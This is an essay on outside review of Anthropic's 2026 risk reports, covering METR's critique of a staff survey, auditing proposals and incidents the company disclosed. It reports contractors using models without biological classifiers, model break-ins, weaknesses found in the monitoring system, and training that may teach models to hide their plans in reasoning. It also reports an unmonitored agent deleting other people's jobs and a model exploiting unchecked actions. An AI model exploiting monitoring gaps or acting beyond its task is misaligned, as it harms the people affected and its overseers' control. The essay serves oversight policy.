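|---|---|---|
| The public | A version with cuts | Criticise the argument, or what remains of it |
| Staff with ordinary clearance | A version with minimal cuts | Report a suspected breach of the rules, anonymously if they wish |
| At least 200 employees | The complete report | Object if the public version hides too much |
| External reviewers | The report, without any text that Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons | Publish a verdict |
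| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The report and the internal criticism of it | Question the executives. The Trust can also order an external review |

Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust must approve the choice. Anthropic gave the Trust this power in April 2026. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who work on the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. Reviewers should understand how tests can mislead, and their income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with AI companies.

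Reviewers may publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, but they must leave out confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost and size. Anthropic asks them to judge its reasoning, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and assess whether the redactions are reasonable and whether any redaction concerns a point where they disagree with the company.

These are good rules, but Anthropic has to follow them only if either the Trust asks for a review (which may be private) or a report is both "significantly redacted" and about a model over the threshold for automated research. A report counts as significantly redacted if the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust finds that readers of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The threshold condition is less clear, because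 Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold was about the company's overall progress, not a particular model. Anthropic could therefore argue that no model has crossed it yet. Requiring a review of every significantly redacted report would remove this ambiguity.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's work on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows what a reviewer can add. Anthropic had rated the risk from automated research as "very low", on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all the work involved. Models had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 staff members.

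The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. In the staff survey, someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. If most of the staff had 49% in mind, the survey would have been a reason for alarm.

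The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its title named the safety level the company was trying to rule in or out, and the company told staff at the start that their answers would be one of the main inputs to that decision. A label above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

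Five of the 16 at first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on the worrying answers biases the result even without pressure, because nobody would find out if any of the other 11 had misread the question in the opposite direction.

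After these conversations, Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, so the correct result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no clear answer. The error was small, but only a reviewer who could question the company about its data was likely to find it.

METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. Surveying more employees would not correct an error that most respondents share.

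Even a perfect survey would have left the argument incomplete, because AI could speed up research dangerously without completely replacing researchers. If it wrote all the code and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, so it could serve as an early warning. METR thought this was probably right but wanted to see an argument for it.

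METR relied on evidence outside Anthropic's original report when it agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had tested the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. With only the evidence in the report, METR would probably have disagreed. A one-line verdict that "METR agrees the risk is very low" would have been true but would have left out that finding, which was the most important one. METR instead rated each major claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and whether it agreed.

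### What changed afterwards

METR sent Anthropic its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft review on 14 April. By 27 April it had written two versions of the review. One assessed the report as it stood, and the other assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer and make clear that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements. METR published both and recommended that readers use the original. Publishing both was a sensible way to let a company fix a mistake while keeping a record of it.

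The reviewers also recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option such as "<1% chance", and asked for measures that would show acceleration earlier. In August, Anthropic used a wider range of evidence. According to Mowshowitz, it tested whether models could find the causes of past problems that its staff had already solved. Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, found the cause of 62.8% of them. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. The company might have made this change even without METR's criticism, since it was also redefining the threshold around the pace of progress.

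The terms of review have improved too. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February review, but METR was free to say it was writing one, so a missing review would have looked suspicious. Anthropic kept the veto for a lighter review of the August report's chapter on misalignment. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses this and says that Anthropic redacted nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the chapter on automated research, METR saw far more internal data. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

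Outside reviews are still too slow. By the time METR finished the February review, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. METR's two reviews of the August report came out 67 and 83 days after the report was published. Anthropic had relied on the report in deciding to release Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September, before either review. The public learned two months after that release that METR thought the July models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. A review that late can correct the record, but it can't help anyone object before the decision.

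### What Anthropic admitted in August

In the August report, the company admitted several things it had good commercial reasons to leave out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes the most serious one. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

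A setting meant for internal use caused the problem by switching off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed it. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, and many of those firms had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

Anthropic then had another model search every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. But it wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us", and it raised its rating of the risk in February from "very low" to "low".

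In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes.

Mowshowitz lists other failures from the same report. Parts of the training process had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing its plans. Anthropic estimates that this affected 5.1% of the relevant training episodes for Mythos Preview. It had previously believed that it had removed almost all such errors, but then found more. An employee had also given an unmonitored agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The company discovered this after the agent deleted other people's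 jobs, apparently by accident.

These disclosures are evidence that risk reports can be candid. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of them but changed his mind, assuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Readers can't check that assumption, and the company did withhold at least one important incident. Anthropic had asked Mythos 5 to review the misalignment chapter, with access to internal messages, documents and code. By The Next Web's account, the model took 24 minutes and reported that the chapter was largely faithful, but that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair and published the report anyway.

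Anthropic deserves credit for printing the objection. But a model reviewing an assessment of itself and related models is a poor substitute for an independent person with the same access. When the report came out, the trustees had the power to order an outside review of it but had not done so. METR's later reviews partly filled the gap, but they covered misalignment and automated research, and the biology failure was in a different chapter. Ordering a review of that chapter alone would have been a good use of the Trust's power.

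### Inspecting a company instead of a document

METR's review of the February report could not have caught the missing biology filters. It didn't cover the chapters on weapons, and Anthropic itself had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A reviewer who reads a report closely can find a bad argument or a number that doesn't match the data. But they would have to test the systems to find a filter that the company wrongly believes is running. They could, for example, send a harmless imitation of a dangerous request through every route people use to reach a model.

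There is some evidence that deeper inspection works. While gathering test transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic noticed a set that its own search for break-ins by its models had missed. Anthropic (2026) reports that these contained a fourth break-in, which it found before METR had begun to read them. A METR staff member also attacked Anthropic's system for monitoring its models and, by Mowshowitz's account, found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about.

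Miles Brundage and colleagues set out a more ambitious plan in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. They argue that publication alone can't show whether a company's claims are true, because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to have deep but secure access to private information, and to examine how a company operates as well as its individual models. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, auditors examine a system for a limited time, while at the highest they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

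Such a scale would prevent a common misunderstanding, because "independently reviewed" could describe a team that spent three weeks reading one document or a team that spent a year inside the company. METR's February review belongs near the bottom of the scale, since METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to its employees' access, which should support much stronger conclusions. But even an employee may not notice deception by colleagues, so it would be premature to put this arrangement at the top.

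Models that a company uses only internally need this kind of inspection most, because no customer or outside critic can test them. Axios reports that staff use one such model, Model 2, "heavily", and that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its clearest tests no longer register improvements. The Next Web reports that the model had not been through the full set of tests that precede a public release.

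Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed. The promise is useful, but the word "significantly" gives the company wide discretion over when it applies.

How much to disclose about internal use depends on the audience. The public can safely know that a more capable model exists, roughly what staff use it for, what proportion of its work nobody monitors, and whether it has caused any serious incidents. Reviewers need the details of how the monitoring could fail. One reason to keep those details out of the public version is that future models may learn from it. If Anthropic published which of a model's actions it never checks, the model might learn where it could misbehave unnoticed. Government officials need enough detail to compare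 companies, and need to hear about a dangerous internal model before the next scheduled report.

### What a safety case adds

A safety case makes a reviewer's work easier because it breaks the argument into claims and ties each claim to evidence. Anthropic's February argument that the risk from automated research was very low would have looked weaker in this form. A reviewer would have seen that the survey supported the claim that AI could not fully automate research, but that the company had made no claim that partial automation could not speed up research dangerously, which its conclusion also required.

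A company can also learn from writing its argument down. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes how a team wrote a couple of pages of argument about each of nine ways a misaligned model could cause harm. The team had practised on imaginary future models, but found that working with a real deployment exposed many constraints that mattered to the argument.

A safety case can also be reduced to a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the Nimrod for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger. But the people involved assumed the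 Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality. BAE had left more than 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified.

The Nimrod safety case also had an outside reviewer. The ministry hired another company, QinetiQ, as its independent adviser, and QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and keeping them short and easy to understand.

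AI companies are open to the same complacency. In its August safety case, Anthropic claims that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. That is reasonable evidence, and Anthropic offers three other claims alongside it, but it resembles the belief that an old aircraft must be safe because it has not yet caught fire. The inference is weaker for AI because each new model is more capable than the ones that behaved well. The report is also 186 pages long, longer than Haddon-Cave had in mind. One protection would be to pay a reviewer to write the best possible argument that the model is dangerous and require the company to answer it, which is harder to do by ticking boxes.

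### Who pays the reviewers, and who checks them

A reviewer who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

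This is unusually good evidence because it comes from real auditors with real clients. It applies less directly to AI, where a second team can't simply measure catastrophic risk again. Random assignment would also make little difference while only a few organisations can do the work. But AI companies could pay into a common fund that someone else controls, and a second reviewer could repeat part of each assessment without seeing the first reviewer's conclusions.

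METR tested Anthropic's November model without payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to see the models and data. If a harsh review could end that access, a reviewer might soften its findings. A law that gave qualified reviewers a right to see the evidence would help more than another rule about payment. The choice of reviewers also needs scrutiny. Anthropic writes that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and it names Accenture, a large consulting firm, as one of its evaluators. In December 2025, Accenture announced a business partnership with Anthropic to help other companies use Anthropic's models. The partnership gives Accenture a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even though it isn't a shareholding.

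Anthropic also commissions a review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. Anthropic says this review does not cover results, so it would not show whether METR or anyone else had judged the risk correctly. Reviewers can make themselves easier to check by recording predictions. If METR estimated a 10% chance of a serious new monitoring failure at a company within six months, and made similar estimates for every company it reviewed, readers could eventually learn how far to trust it.

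### Where expertise runs out

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". Good reviewers can tell the public whether the accounting is honest, but they can't decide for the public whether the risk is worth taking.

METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low in July 2026, but this is a technical judgement. Somebody could accept it and still think that even a low risk is too much for a private company to impose. Anthropic concluded in the August report that the benefits of its work justify the risk, and Mowshowitz replies that it obviously can't be objective about this. METR would be more objective, but it has no better claim to speak for the people at risk. Anthropic's rules select reviewers for their knowledge of dangerous capabilities, which qualifies them to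 check a survey but doesn't help them decide how many lives a medical advance is worth.

Reviewers' technical work also involves hidden value judgements. METR had to decide how much evidence was enough to agree with "very low", and another careful reviewer might have withheld agreement until Anthropic repeated the survey. Under the rules, reviewers also assess whether the cuts in a report strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency. Specialists can judge how much a cut hides, but their expertise doesn't settle the political question of how much secrecy a company deserves.

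Reviewers could separate the question of how large a risk is from the question of whether it is acceptable. A reviewer might write that the evidence supports a yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 but not below 1 in 100,000, rather than agreeing that the risk is low. Legislators, or a panel of ordinary citizens who could question the reviewers, could then say which level they would accept. The panel wouldn't need to see any virology details, but it would have to trust that the reviewers had described the evidence fairly.

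Such a panel would need authority, and at present even the reviewers have little. If they think a cut hides something the public needs to know, they can publish their disagreement, but they can't restore the passage or delay a release while Anthropic answers their objections. Anthropic could give the trustees both powers, but it could also take them away, so it would be better for a legislature to grant them.
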